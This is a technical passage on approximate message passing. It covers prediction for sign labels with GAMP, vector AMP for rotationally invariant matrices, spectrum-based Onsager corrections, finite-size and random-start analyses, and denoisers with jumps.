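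Later steps need an integral, because the predictions $\omega$ now vary from label to label. Write $\omega=\sqrt{q}\,\xi$ with $\xi$ a standard Gaussian, and let $u=\omega/\sqrt{1-q}$. Given $\omega$, the label is $+1$ with probability $\Phi(u)$ and $-1$ with probability $\Phi(-u)$. Averaging $g_{\rm out}^2$ over the two cases gives

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{1-q}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\frac{\phi(u)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\Phi(-u)}\right],\qquad u=\xi\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

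The fraction in the expectation is largest at $u=0$, where it equals $2/\pi$, and it is only 0.13 at $u=2$. Labels close to the predicted boundary carry most of the information. Iterating the two equations numerically gives the following:

| Step $t$ | Signal strength $r_{t-1}$ | Overlap $q_t$ | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.389 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.462 | 26.2% |
| 3 | 0.922 | 0.480 | 25.6% |
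| 4 | 0.940 | 0.484 | 25.5% |
| limit | 0.947 | 0.486 | 25.4% |

A different prior changes only the equation for $q$. If the weights are $\pm1$, the same $r_0=0.637$ gives a first overlap of 0.415 instead of 0.389.

A learner could also ignore the output rule and treat the labels as linear outputs. Each label multiplied by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ equals $z$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with $z$ and has variance $\pi/2-1\approx0.571$. The remainder is neither Gaussian nor independent of $z$, but with a linear $g_{\rm out}$ the general recursion uses only second moments, so it reduces to state evolution for linear regression with $\Delta=0.571$. At $\alpha=1$ the squared error settles at 0.522 and the classification error at 25.7%, barely worse than the optimum. The first step is identical, because at $\omega=0$ both versions of $g_{\rm out}$ are proportional to the label. The gap widens with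 more data, and at $\alpha=10$ the linear treatment misclassifies 7.8% of new inputs, compared with 4.4% for the exact output function. The linear version keeps adjusting predictions that are already on the correct side and far from the boundary, whereas the exact function barely changes them.

### Predicting the labels of new inputs

For a new input $x$, the learner computes $\omega_{\rm new}=x\cdot w^t$. A new input needs no Onsager term, and the pair $(x\cdot w^*,\omega_{\rm new})$ has the same joint distribution as the pairs $(z_\mu,\omega_\mu)$ inside the algorithm. We can therefore estimate the error on new data from the training set. For sign labels, the fraction of training labels that disagree with the sign of $\omega_\mu$ tends to the classification error on new inputs. Using $(Xw^t)_\mu$ in place of $\omega_\mu$ would underestimate this error.

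There are two natural ways to turn $\omega_{\rm new}$ into a predicted label. The *plug-in* prediction applies the output rule to $\omega_{\rm new}$ as if it were the true weighted sum. The *posterior-averaged* prediction allows for the remaining uncertainty. In the Bayes-optimal setting, $z_{\rm new}$ is Gaussian with mean $\omega_{\rm new}$ and variance $V=\rho-q$, so for a noiseless rule $y=\varphi(z)$ the averaged prediction is

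$$\hat y=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\varphi(\omega_{\rm new}+\sqrt V\,\xi)\big].$$

Because $\hat y$ is the mean of the label given $\omega_{\rm new}$, its squared error is $\mathbb{E}[y^2]-\mathbb{E}[\hat y^2]$, which depends on the data only through $q$. Barbier and colleagues prove that, if the state evolution claim holds, this expression evaluated at the overlap $q_t$ is the error of GAMP at step $t$. If $q_t$ converges to the overlap of the exact posterior, no method can make better predictions.

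The two predictions can differ greatly. Before any data arrive, $\omega_{\rm new}=0$, and for $y=|z|$ with $\rho=1$ the plug-in prediction is 0, with mean squared error 1. The averaged prediction is the mean of $|z|$, about 0.80, with mean squared error 0.36. Its error is lower because it uses the typical size of a label, which is known even without any information about $w^*$.

For sign labels the averaged prediction is $2\Phi(\omega_{\rm new}/\sqrt V)-1$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. With $\rho=1$ its squared error is $1-\frac2\pi\arcsin q$, or 0.68 in the worked example with $\alpha=1$. The plug-in prediction $\mathrm{sign}(\omega_{\rm new})$ has squared error 4 on every mistake and 1.02 on average, slightly worse than the error of 1 from always predicting 0. The two predictions get the same fraction of labels correct, because the averaged prediction has the same sign as $\omega_{\rm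 new}$, which is always the more probable label.

Barbier and colleagues observe that practitioners often use the plug-in prediction because most algorithms for these models return only an estimate of the weights, without a posterior distribution. GAMP also returns $V$, which in the proportional limit is the only additional number needed to compute the average.

If the learner assumes the wrong prior or output rule, its $V$ no longer describes the true uncertainty. Given $\omega_{\rm new}$, the true weighted sum has mean $(m/q)\,\omega_{\rm new}$ and variance $\rho-m^2/q$. If $m$ is less than $q$, predictions based on $\omega_{\rm new}$ are too extreme. State evolution gives $m$ and $q$, so it predicts the size of this miscalibration as well as the classification error.

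## Vector approximate message passing for structured data matrices

AMP and GAMP assume a data matrix with independent entries, and their predictions can fail badly when the entries are dependent. For example, the symmetric iteration $x^{t+1} = Ax^t - x^{t-1}$ keeps $|x^t|^2/d$ at 1 when $A$ is Gaussian. Suppose instead that half of the eigenvalues of $A$ are $+1$ and half are $-1$, with eigenvectors in random directions. The entries still have mean zero and variance $1/d$, and each is approximately Gaussian for large $d$. But $A^2 = I$, so $x^2 = A^2x^0 - x^0 = 0$, whereas state evolution predicts $|x^2|^2/d = 1$.

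The entries of this matrix look right individually, but its eigenvalues differ from those of a Gaussian matrix, which the Onsager term and state evolution both rely on.

### How AMP goes wrong

In linear regression, the first part of AMP to fail when $X$ is structured is its formula for the noise variance. The error in a reading contains the term $(I - X^\top X/\alpha)(w^t-w^*)$. If $w^t - w^*$ points in a direction unrelated to $X$, this term has variance $E_t$ times the average of $(1-\ell/\alpha)^2$ over the $d$ eigenvalues $\ell$ of $X^\top X$. The average is $1/\alpha$ for a Gaussian matrix, which gives the $E_t/\alpha$ in state evolution. For a matrix with $n<d$ orthogonal rows of unit length, it is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so AMP's formula overstates the noise.

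Correcting the variance formula in state evolution is not enough to make its predictions reliable for structured matrices. *Orthogonal AMP* (Ma and Ping, 2016) tested AMP on 5,734 randomly chosen rows of an $8{,}192\times8{,}192$ discrete cosine transform, a matrix common in compressed sensing. Its denoisers subtracted different multiples of the input from the soft threshold, which lowers the average slope. State evolution predicted the final error to within 1% for every denoiser when the matrix was Gaussian, but its predictions were unreliable for the cosine matrix. With the variance formula for orthogonal rows, they were accurate only when the average slope was zero, which also makes the Onsager term vanish.

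AMP can also diverge. In the earlier worked example with $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.2$, if the denoiser is held at its final slope of 0.85, the error along each eigenvector of $X^\top X$ follows its own recursion. This recursion is stable only if the corresponding eigenvalue of $X^\top X/\alpha$ is below 3.10. The largest eigenvalue for a Gaussian matrix is 2.91, only slightly below this limit. If the entries of $X$ have a mean of one tenth of their standard deviation and $d=1{,}000$, one eigenvalue is above 10, and AMP multiplies the error in that direction by roughly $-8$ at every step. A correlation of only 0.01 between every pair of columns has the same effect.

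### Right-orthogonally invariant matrices

A *right-orthogonally invariant* matrix is a random matrix $X$ with the same distribution as $XO_0$ for every fixed orthogonal matrix $O_0$. Equivalently, its singular value decomposition is

$$X = U S\, O^\top,$$

where $O$ is uniformly distributed over the $d\times d$ orthogonal matrices and independent of $U$ and $S$. The singular values in $S$ and the left singular vectors in $U$ can be anything, apart from mild regularity conditions.

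This class includes Gaussian matrices and matrices with orthogonal rows in random directions. It also allows samples that are correlated with one another or differ in scale, because multiplying a Gaussian matrix on the left by any fixed matrix preserves the invariance.

The definition requires only the right singular vectors to be generic. This excludes any special relation between the data and the coordinates of $w^*$. For example, the direction $(1,\dots,1)$ is special if the entries have a nonzero mean, and smooth patterns are special if the columns are neighbouring pixels. Correlated columns are allowed only when the directions of the correlation are random. The definition also rules out a data matrix that depends on $w^*$.

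### Two estimators that exchange readings

Rangan, Schniter and Fletcher (2016), in *Vector Approximate Message Passing*, start from the same posterior as AMP but factor it using two copies of the weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, constrained to be equal. The prior applies to $w_1$ and the likelihood of the labels to $w_2$. The resulting factor graph has only two variable nodes, both vector-valued, and no loops, whereas AMP's graph has a node for each weight. They run belief propagation on this graph, approximating each message by a Gaussian with the same variance in every coordinate.

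The result, *vector approximate message passing* (VAMP), alternates between two estimators. One knows the prior and ignores the labels, and the other knows the labels and ignores the prior. Let $R^t$ be a noisy reading of the weights with precision (inverse variance) $r_t$. The first half of a step denoises it:

$$w^t = \eta(R^t;r_t),\qquad p_t = r_t\Big/\,\frac1d\sum_i\eta'(R^t_i;r_t),$$

$$\tilde r_t = p_t - r_t,\qquad \tilde R^t = \frac{p_t\,w^t - r_tR^t}{\tilde r_t}.$$

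When $\eta$ is the posterior mean, $p_t$ is the precision of $w^t$, the inverse of its average posterior variance. Combining independent Gaussian evidence adds the precisions, so subtracting $r_t$ removes the reading's contribution. The new reading $\tilde R^t$ therefore contains only the information the prior added.

The second half treats $\tilde R^t$ as the centre of a Gaussian prior with precision $\tilde r_t$ and solves the resulting least-squares problem:

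$$u^t = \Big(\frac{X^\top X}{\Delta}+\tilde r_t I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac{X^\top y}{\Delta}+\tilde r_t\tilde R^t\Big),\qquad \frac1{\tilde p_t} = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\ell_i/\Delta+\tilde r_t},$$

$$r_{t+1} = \tilde p_t-\tilde r_t,\qquad R^{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_t\,u^t-\tilde r_t\tilde R^t}{r_{t+1}}.$$

This time the subtraction removes the information that came in through $\tilde R^t$, and leaves what the labels added.

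For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is $\frac{r}{1+r}R$ with precision $1+r$, so $\tilde r = 1$ and $\tilde R = 0$ for any $R$. The denoiser therefore passes exactly the prior to the linear estimator, which computes the ridge solution, the exact answer, in a single step. AMP needed about a dozen steps on the same problem.

One singular value decomposition at the start avoids computing a new matrix inverse at every step. Each step then takes one multiplication by the matrix of right singular vectors and one by its transpose, much like a step of AMP.

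### Why the subtraction works

With $a_t = r_t/p_t$ for the average slope of the denoiser, the first subtraction becomes

$$\tilde R^t = \frac{\eta(R^t;r_t)-a_tR^t}{1-a_t}.$$

The right-hand side has average slope zero as a function of $R^t$, a property that Ma and Ping call *divergence-free*. By Stein's lemma, the error in $\tilde R^t$ is then uncorrelated with the noise in $R^t$, which addresses the dependence that the Onsager term corrects for in AMP.

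The linear half has a matching property. If $\varepsilon$ is the label noise, the error of the new reading is

$$R^{t+1}-w^* = O D_t\, O^\top(\tilde R^t-w^*) + (\text{a term linear in }\varepsilon),$$

where $D_t$ is diagonal and its entries average to zero. The matrix $O^\top$ turns the old error into a random direction, $D_t$ rescales its coordinates, and $O$ turns it back. The inner product of the old error and the new one is a weighted average of the entries of $D_t$, which tends to zero. Each estimator thus receives an error that is uncorrelated with the one it sent out.

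Ma and Ping built orthogonal AMP on these two conditions. Its linear step can use $X^\top$, a pseudo-inverse or the full least-squares estimator, rescaled so that the average of the diagonal entries is zero. With the least-squares choice, the algorithm is nearly the same as VAMP. According to Rangan and colleagues, orthogonal AMP differs in how it approximates some variances and in its use of a matrix inverse. Ma and Ping derived their state evolution from two independence assumptions, which they said they could not prove. Takeuchi proved state evolution for a closely related algorithm on unitarily invariant matrices, the complex-valued counterpart of the class above, in *Rigorous Dynamics of Expectation-Propagation-Based Signal Recovery from Unitarily Invariant Measurements* (2017).

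### State evolution for VAMP

Let $E(r)$ be the error of the posterior mean in the scalar Gaussian channel, and let

$$\tilde E(\tilde r) = \lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\Delta}{\ell_i+\Delta\tilde r}$$

be the error of the linear estimator. When the learner knows the true prior and noise level, state evolution is

$$\tilde r_t = \frac1{E(r_t)}-r_t,\qquad r_{t+1} = \frac1{\tilde E(\tilde r_t)}-\tilde r_t.$$

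The first function depends only on the prior, and the second only on the eigenvalues and the noise. As in AMP, $R^t$ behaves like $w^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/r_t$, so the overlap is $m_t = q_t = \rho - E(r_t)$.

Rangan and colleagues prove a more general version in which the denoiser need not be the posterior mean. If the reading has true noise variance $\tau_t^2$ and the denoiser has error $E_t$ and average slope $a_t$, the error variance of $\tilde R^t$ is

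$$\frac{E_t-a_t^2\tau_t^2}{(1-a_t)^2}.$$

Expanding the square and applying Stein's lemma to the cross term gives the formula. With a mismatched denoiser, the same two formulas as in AMP give $m$ and $q$ from $\tau_t$.

The theorem holds for a fixed number of steps as $d$ grows. It assumes bounded singular values, a Lipschitz denoiser that acts on each coordinate separately, and $0<a_t<1$. If $a_t$ is outside that range, the subtraction can produce negative variances. The condition on $a_t$ always holds for a posterior mean with the correct noise level, but it can fail when the denoiser is mismatched and the prior is not log-concave.

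The proof adapts the conditioning argument of Bayati and Montanari. The algorithm uses the random part of $X$ only through multiplications by $O$ and $O^\top$. Given these products, the undetermined part of $O$ is again a uniformly random rotation of the remaining directions.

VAMP also tends to need fewer steps than AMP on Gaussian matrices. At $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta=0.2$, with weights of variance 1, AMP's first noisy estimate of the weights has signal-to-noise ratio $\alpha/(\Delta+1)=1.67$. VAMP's first linear step gives 5.74, because it inverts $X^\top X+\Delta I$ while AMP only multiplies by $X^\top$. When Ma and Ping ran both algorithms on a Gaussian matrix with $\pm1$ weights, both reached the same error, but the least-squares version took fewer steps.

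### Fixed points and the best possible error

At a fixed point both estimators have the same precision, since $r+\tilde r = 1/E(r)$ and $r+\tilde r=1/\tilde E(\tilde r)$. Eliminating $\tilde r$ leaves two equations,

$$E = E(r),\qquad r = \mathcal R(-E),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the *R-transform* of $X^\top X/\Delta$, a function that encodes its eigenvalue distribution. To compute $\mathcal R(-E)$, find the $\tilde r$ at which $\tilde E(\tilde r)=E$ and take $1/E-\tilde r$.

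For a Gaussian matrix the R-transform gives $r=\alpha/(\Delta+E)$, which is the fixed point of AMP. For orthogonal unit rows it gives

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\Delta+(1-\alpha)/\tilde r}.$$

With a Gaussian prior, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the error is 0.58 for orthogonal rows and 0.62 for a Gaussian matrix.

The same two equations come from the *replica method*, a non-rigorous calculation from statistical physics that predicts the error of the exact posterior mean. If the equations have a single solution and the replica prediction is correct, VAMP attains the smallest possible error. Ma and Ping found the same agreement for orthogonal AMP and showed that the noise variances in its state evolution decrease monotonically. The replica prediction has been proved for Gaussian matrices. *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports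 that it has also been proved for linear regression with other invariant matrices when the singular values lie in a sufficiently narrow range.

### Tests on badly conditioned matrices

Rangan and colleagues generated $512\times1{,}024$ matrices with random singular vectors and singular values in a geometric progression. The *condition number*, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, ranged from 1 to one million. About 10% of the weights were nonzero, with Gaussian values, and the signal had 10,000 times the power of the noise (40 decibels). They reported the median normalised error, $|w-w^*|^2/|w^*|^2$, over 500 draws.

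AMP diverged even under mild ill-conditioning, probably because ill-conditioning increases the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/\alpha$. At a condition number of 10, this eigenvalue is about 9.3, compared with 5.8 for a Gaussian matrix of the same shape. Damping, which averages each update with the previous one, extended AMP's range only somewhat. VAMP stayed close to the replica prediction at every condition number tested, and at 1 and 1,000 it followed its state evolution at every iteration. The VAMP implementation also used slight damping, with a weight of 0.97 on each new update.

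An earlier algorithm called S-AMP has the same fixed points as VAMP, but it diverged in these tests about as readily as AMP did. Good fixed points therefore don't guarantee convergence. VAMP's advantage is that state evolution also describes its iterations before it reaches a fixed point.

The second test used independent Gaussian entries with a nonzero mean, which breaks right-orthogonal invariance. AMP again diverged, even for small means. VAMP matched the replica prediction for means from 0.001 to 10, although the entries' standard deviation was only about 0.044. With a mean of 1, VAMP deviated slightly from its state evolution at first but matched it after about ten iterations. A damped GAMP that first removes the mean did equally well, so a nonzero mean alone is a weaker reason to prefer VAMP than ill-conditioning.

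At a condition number of 1 the rows are orthogonal and AMP does converge. The averages over 1,000 draws then show how much it loses by assuming the wrong spectrum:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Replica prediction | VAMP | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.0509 | 0.0527 | 0.0542 |
| 20 dB | 0.00350 | 0.00357 | 0.00362 |
| 30 dB | 0.000275 | 0.000284 | 0.000285 |

At 10 decibels the standard error is about 0.0004, so VAMP's advantage over AMP is too large to be sampling error, but it is under 3%. The advantage disappears at 30 decibels. VAMP's error is 2% to 4% above the prediction, which Rangan and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the matrices. In the Bayes-optimal setting, the normalised overlap $m/\rho$ is one minus the normalised error, so the predicted overlap at 10 decibels is 0.949.

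When comparing algorithms, the number of iterations they need can matter more than their final error. Ma and Ping tested orthogonal AMP and AMP on the cosine matrix and recorded how sparse the weights had to be for recovery. After 50 iterations, orthogonal AMP could recover considerably less sparse weights than AMP could. AMP nearly matched this result after 500 iterations. When a matrix has orthogonal rows, orthogonal AMP's least-squares step needs no matrix inverse, so the two algorithms require the same amount of computation per iteration.

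### Nonlinear outputs

Schniter, Rangan and Fletcher (2016), in *Vector Approximate Message Passing for the Generalized Linear Model*, extend VAMP by treating the weighted sums $z=Xw$ as a second unknown vector. One denoiser estimates the weights from the prior, and another estimates each $z_\mu$ from its label, using the same posterior mean as GAMP's output function. Removing the known part from each estimate leaves a reading $\tilde R$ of $w$ with precision $\tilde r$, and a reading $\tilde P$ of $z$ with precision $\tilde s$. The linear step combines them:

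$$u = \big(\tilde s\,X^\top X+\tilde r I\big)^{-1}\big(\tilde s\,X^\top\tilde P+\tilde r\tilde R\big),\qquad \hat z = Xu.$$

This is ordinary least squares with $\tilde P$ in place of the labels and noise variance $1/\tilde s$. When the outputs are linear, $\tilde P=y$ and $1/\tilde s=\Delta$ at every step, and the algorithm reduces to VAMP.

For sign outputs, suppose the current belief is that each $z_\mu$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior mean of $z_\mu$ given $y_\mu$ is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,y_\mu$, and its variance is $1-2/\pi$. Removing the current belief's contribution from this posterior gives $\tilde P_\mu=\sqrt{\pi/2}\,y_\mu$ with noise variance $\pi/2-1\approx0.571$. The learner in the previous section that treated signs as linear outputs used the same rescaled labels and noise level. It kept them fixed, whereas VAMP recomputes them as its estimate of $z$ improves.

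Schniter and colleagues tested the algorithm on 2,048 sign labels and 512 weights, 16 of them nonzero, with the same kind of geometric singular values. Damped GAMP recovered the weights only up to a condition number of about 1,000, while VAMP recovered them up to one million in fewer than 20 iterations. Where both worked, VAMP took about 10 iterations, compared with 30 to 40 for GAMP. Schniter and colleagues left the proof of the Gaussian model behind the algorithm to later work.

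### Corrections computed from the spectrum

VAMP changes the estimators so that no Onsager term is needed. Fan (2020), in *Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Rotationally Invariant Matrices*, instead keeps the form of AMP and changes the Onsager term to one that depends on the *free cumulants* $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ of the eigenvalue distribution. These are combinations of the average powers of the eigenvalues. The first two are the mean and the variance, and when the mean is zero, the fourth is the average fourth power minus twice the square of the variance.

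For the symmetric iteration, let $b_s$ be the average slope of $f$ at step $s$. Using the explicit coefficients that Zhong, Wang and Fan (2021), in *Approximate Message Passing for orthogonally invariant ensembles*, give, the corrected iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = Af(x^t)-\kappa_1f(x^t)-\kappa_2b_tf(x^{t-1})-\kappa_3b_tb_{t-1}f(x^{t-2})-\cdots$$

and continues back to $f(x^0)$. For a Gaussian matrix $\kappa_2=1$ and every other free cumulant is zero, so only the usual Onsager term remains. The further terms correspond to the longer routes by which a coordinate influences itself. With Gaussian entries those contributions cancel, but with another spectrum they generally do not.

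The variances change as well. Writing $f^t$ for $f(x^t)$, the variance of $x^2$ is

$$\kappa_2\frac{|f^1|^2}{d}+2\kappa_3b_1\frac{f^0\cdot f^1}{d}+\kappa_4b_1^2\frac{|f^0|^2}{d}.$$

The matrix with eigenvalues $\pm1$ has $\kappa_2=1$, $\kappa_3=0$ and $\kappa_4=-1$. With $f(x)=x$ this formula gives $1-1=0$, which agrees with the vanishing second iterate.

Manfred Opper, Burak Çakmak and Ole Winther derived these formulas by non-rigorous methods. Fan later proved them, along with a version for rectangular matrices. Zhong and colleagues extended the result to several vectors at once.

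Fan's version needs only multiplications by the matrix, with no decomposition or inverse, and allows denoisers with nonzero average slope, but it has to keep all earlier iterates and needs an estimate of the free cumulants. *Unifying AMP Algorithms for Rotationally-Invariant Models* (2024) relates the two approaches and notes that the original AMP for compressed sensing can be rewritten as an orthogonal AMP algorithm. *Orthogonal Approximate Message Passing Algorithms for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models* (2026) extends the orthogonal form beyond regression, using it to recover hidden vectors from a rectangular matrix with rotationally invariant noise.

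### Optimal estimation from a spectral start

With outputs such as $y=|z|$, VAMP, like GAMP, needs a first estimate that points slightly towards $w^*$ or $-w^*$. Earlier proofs assumed that this estimate was also independent of $X$, but no such estimate is available in practice. Zhang and colleagues remove this assumption for matrices with generic left and right singular vectors. They start from the leading eigenvector of $X^\top\mathrm{diag}(\mathcal T(y))X$, where $\mathcal T$ is a function of the label that they optimise, and prove state evolution for the VAMP iterations that follow. This eigenvector depends on $X$, but a linear version of the algorithm aligns with it after enough iterations. Their proof uses this fact to extend state evolution to the first estimate.

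For noiseless absolute-value outputs, their condition for the eigenvector to have nonzero overlap becomes

$$\alpha > \frac32\cdot\frac{\langle\ell\rangle^2}{\langle\ell^2\rangle},$$

where the brackets average over the $d$ eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. For a Gaussian matrix $\langle\ell\rangle=\alpha$ and $\langle\ell^2\rangle=\alpha^2+\alpha$, which gives a threshold of $\alpha=1/2$. If the columns are orthogonal and of equal length, the formula gives $3/2$, although the theorem itself requires some spread in the singular values. A flat spectrum helps in linear regression, but here it triples the amount of data needed for a start. The general condition coincides with a conjectured limit for all efficient algorithms.

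The fixed points of the full algorithm correspond one to one with the solutions of the replica equations for the best possible error. These equations are still a conjecture for most output rules.

In simulations with 1,000 weights, three spectra, and absolute-value or Poisson outputs, the measured overlaps matched the theory, and VAMP typically converged within ten steps. GAMP, the natural choice for Gaussian data, was significantly worse and in some cases ended up less accurate than its spectral initialization. Results were similar on two data matrices from genomics, where VAMP did best of the five methods tested and stayed close to the theory. Those matrices are not exactly invariant, so the agreement suggests that the theory holds beyond its assumptions.

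In the simulations with absolute-value outputs and a Gaussian prior, VAMP also did worse than the exact posterior mean at some values of $\alpha$. A better correction cannot close this gap. For all three spectra, the replica equations have several solutions at these values, and VAMP stops at a worse one than the exact posterior mean reaches. For two of the spectra, there is a range of $\alpha$ in which the posterior mean should recover $w^*$ perfectly while VAMP is ineffective.

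## Accuracy at finite size, in long runs and on non-Gaussian data

The state evolution theorems for AMP, GAMP and VAMP assume a fixed number of steps, a dimension that goes to infinity, and a random data matrix with a convenient distribution. In practice, the dimension is finite, the number of steps needed may grow with the size of the problem, and the data may not follow such a distribution. The predictions still often hold in simulations well outside these conditions, and much of the recent theory is an attempt to explain why.

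### Finite dimension

Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, bound the chance that AMP for linear regression strays from its prediction. They assume a Gaussian matrix, Lipschitz denoisers, and weights and label noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For any average over coordinates that the original theorem covers, such as the squared error,

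$$\Pr\big(|\text{measured}-\text{predicted}|\ge\epsilon\big)\le K_t\,e^{-\kappa_t n\epsilon^2}.$$

At a fixed step $t$ the typical deviation is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the constants are very poor. Apart from an unspecified constant raised to the power $2t$, $\kappa_t$ is $1/(t!)^{22}$, so at $t=5$ the factorial alone divides the exponent by about $10^{46}$. The bound thus gives a rate but no usable guarantee for a particular problem. It also requires the number of steps to grow more slowly than $\log n/\log\log n$, which is only about 5 when $n$ is a million. In practice, as the paper notes, agreement with state evolution is excellent with a few hundred samples.

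Reeves (2025), in *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling*, gets a sharper result by comparing whole vectors. He constructs the real iterates $x^t$ and the idealised process $y^t$ that state evolution describes from the same random matrix, and shows that over a fixed number of steps

$$\Pr\Big(\max_t|x^t-y^t|\ge C\sqrt r\Big)\le 2e^{-r},\qquad 0\le r\le d,$$

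where $C$ does not depend on $d$. The vectors themselves have length of order $\sqrt d$, so the relative error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The result holds for any algorithm that combines multiplications by a Gaussian matrix with Lipschitz functions of the past iterates, including gradient descent and AMP with non-separable denoisers. For non-separable functions, earlier theorems showed that the relative error vanishes but gave no rate.

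The distance between the vectors cannot go to zero. After one multiplication $x=Af$ by the symmetric Gaussian matrix $A$, with $|f|^2=d$, the variance of $x$ is 1 in every direction except along $f$, where it is 2 because the diagonal entries of $A$ have twice the variance of the others. State evolution uses variance 1 along $f$ too, so its standard deviation there is too small by $\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, whatever the dimension.

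Reeves's constant $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the bound is useful for about $\log d$ steps. His example shows that no general bound can do much better. In it, each step multiplies the last iterate by a number above 1, which also magnifies every early discrepancy.

Many AMP runs converge, though, and then early discrepancies should shrink. Li and Wei (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models*, prove this for a problem called $\mathbb{Z}_2$ *synchronisation*. The hidden vector $w^*$ consists of $d$ signs, and the data are the symmetric matrix

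$$Y=\frac{\lambda}{d}\,w^*w^{*\top}+A,$$

where $A$ is the same Gaussian matrix as before, now playing the role of noise. When $\lambda<1$, no method does better than the estimate zero in the limit. AMP for this problem is the symmetric iteration with $Y$ in place of $A$ and a rescaled tanh as the denoiser.

Li and Wei write each iterate as a multiple of $w^*$, plus a combination of independent Gaussian vectors, plus a residual. Older proofs built each iterate from the previous ones, which are only approximately Gaussian, so every step added the errors of all earlier steps again and the error bound grew exponentially. In the new decomposition the vectors are exactly Gaussian and only the residual contributes error. Near the solution, each step multiplies the old residual by a factor below one and adds a small new error. When $\lambda$ is fixed slightly above 1 and AMP starts from the leading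 eigenvector of $Y$, state evolution therefore stays accurate for nearly $d/(\log d)^7$ steps, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{t\log d/d}$ after $t$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. This also confirmed a conjecture that AMP needs no separate optimisation stage afterwards.

### Starting from a random guess

A start from an eigenvector has a substantial overlap with $w^*$, but a random start doesn't. If $w^0$ has independent random entries, the overlap $w^0\cdot w^*/d$ is an average of $d$ numbers with random signs, so its size is about $1/\sqrt d$. State evolution takes $d$ to infinity first, which makes this overlap zero. In $\mathbb{Z}_2$ synchronisation, where $w^*$ and $-w^*$ explain the data equally well, it then predicts zero overlap at every iteration.

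In a real run the overlap is small but not zero, and it can grow. If it starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ and grows by a factor $c>1$ at each step, it takes about $\frac12\log d/\log c$ steps to reach a size that does not depend on $d$. This number of steps increases with $d$, so a theorem about a fixed number of steps does not cover this growth.

Li, Fan and Wei (2023), in *Approximate message passing from random initialization with applications to $\mathbb{Z}_2$ synchronization*, work out the escape in detail. After rescaling, each iterate is approximately $s_t w^*$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where $s_t$ is the signal strength. While $s_t$ is tiny, the tanh is almost linear, and

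$$s_{t+1}\approx\lambda\,(s_t+g_t),\qquad g_t\sim\mathcal N(0,1/d).$$

The random term $g_t$ is the chance alignment of the noise with $w^*$. At the start it is as large as the signal and can even flip the sign of $s_t$. But because $\lambda>1$, the iteration amplifies $s_t$, and after order $\log d$ steps $|s_t|$ has grown to about $d^{-1/4}$, where the fresh noise no longer matters. The signal then grows exponentially to about $\sqrt{\lambda^2-1}$, comparable to its size from an eigenvector start, and state evolution applies from there. For a fixed $\lambda$ this growth takes order $\log d/(\lambda-1)$ steps in total, and the description remains valid for about $d/(\log d)^2$ steps.

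With $d=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=1.2$, growth from 0.01 to 0.66 at a factor of 1.2 per step takes about 23 steps, and a problem a hundred times larger needs only 13 more. This rough count fits the simulations that Li and colleagues ran at this size, averaged over 20 matrices for each of two values of $\lambda$. AMP from a random start took several tens of iterations to become nearly as accurate as AMP from the eigenvector. Computing the eigenvector also takes several tens of multiplications by $Y$, so the random start requires little or no extra computation.

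The corresponding question for generalised linear models was open until recently. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* (Chen, Shen and Xu, 2026) settles it for noiseless labels $y=z^2$, which are equivalent to absolute-value labels. With a Gaussian data matrix, the signal strength initially follows $s_{t+1}\approx\sqrt{2\alpha}\,s_t$ plus noise of variance $5/d$. The growth factor exceeds 1 when $\alpha>1/2$, the same threshold as for a spectral start. Without the noise, which on average speeds up growth, the signal strength would take about 13 steps to grow a hundredfold at $\alpha=1$ and 50 steps at $\alpha=0.6$.

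After the escape, AMP's behaviour depends on a second threshold, $\alpha\approx1.13$. Between the two thresholds, AMP settles at an imperfect estimate, and the proof shows that it follows state evolution for about $d^{1/3}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Above the second threshold, AMP reaches any fixed accuracy short of perfect recovery in order $\log d$ steps. The theorem does not cover $\alpha$ exactly at the second threshold. The decomposition behind the proof applies broadly to generalised linear models, but the growth argument is specific to phase retrieval, so the escape has to be proved separately for other symmetric output rules.

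### Denoisers with jumps

The usual proofs show that the readings are close to ideal Gaussian ones, then assume that close readings give close estimates. A Lipschitz denoiser guarantees this. The sign function, the natural choice for getting a ±1 estimate at every step, does not, because a tiny change in a reading near zero can change the estimate by 2.

The Onsager term also goes wrong. It uses the average slope of the denoiser, and the sign function has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so the standard recipe gives no correction at all. Ranasinghe, Takahashi and de Abreu (2026), in *On the State Evolution of Approximate Message Passing with Discontinuous Denoisers*, show that the coefficient has to include a boundary term:

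$$b_t=\frac1\alpha\Big(\frac1d\sum_i\eta_t'(R_i^t)+\sum_j\Delta_j\,p_t(\beta_j)\Big).$$

The denoiser jumps by $\Delta_j$ at $\beta_j$, and $p_t$ is the probability density that state evolution predicts for a reading. For $\pm1$ weights and the sign function, the bracket equals $2\phi(1/\tau_t)/\tau_t$, or 0.22 at $\tau_t^2=0.25$, where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density.

A steep tanh shows where the extra term comes from. It rises from $-1$ to $1$ inside a narrow band around zero. Few readings fall in the band, but the slope there is large, so the average slope stays near 0.22 however narrow the band is, provided $d$ is large enough. At a fixed $d$, narrowing the band eventually leaves no readings in it, and the measured average drops to zero.

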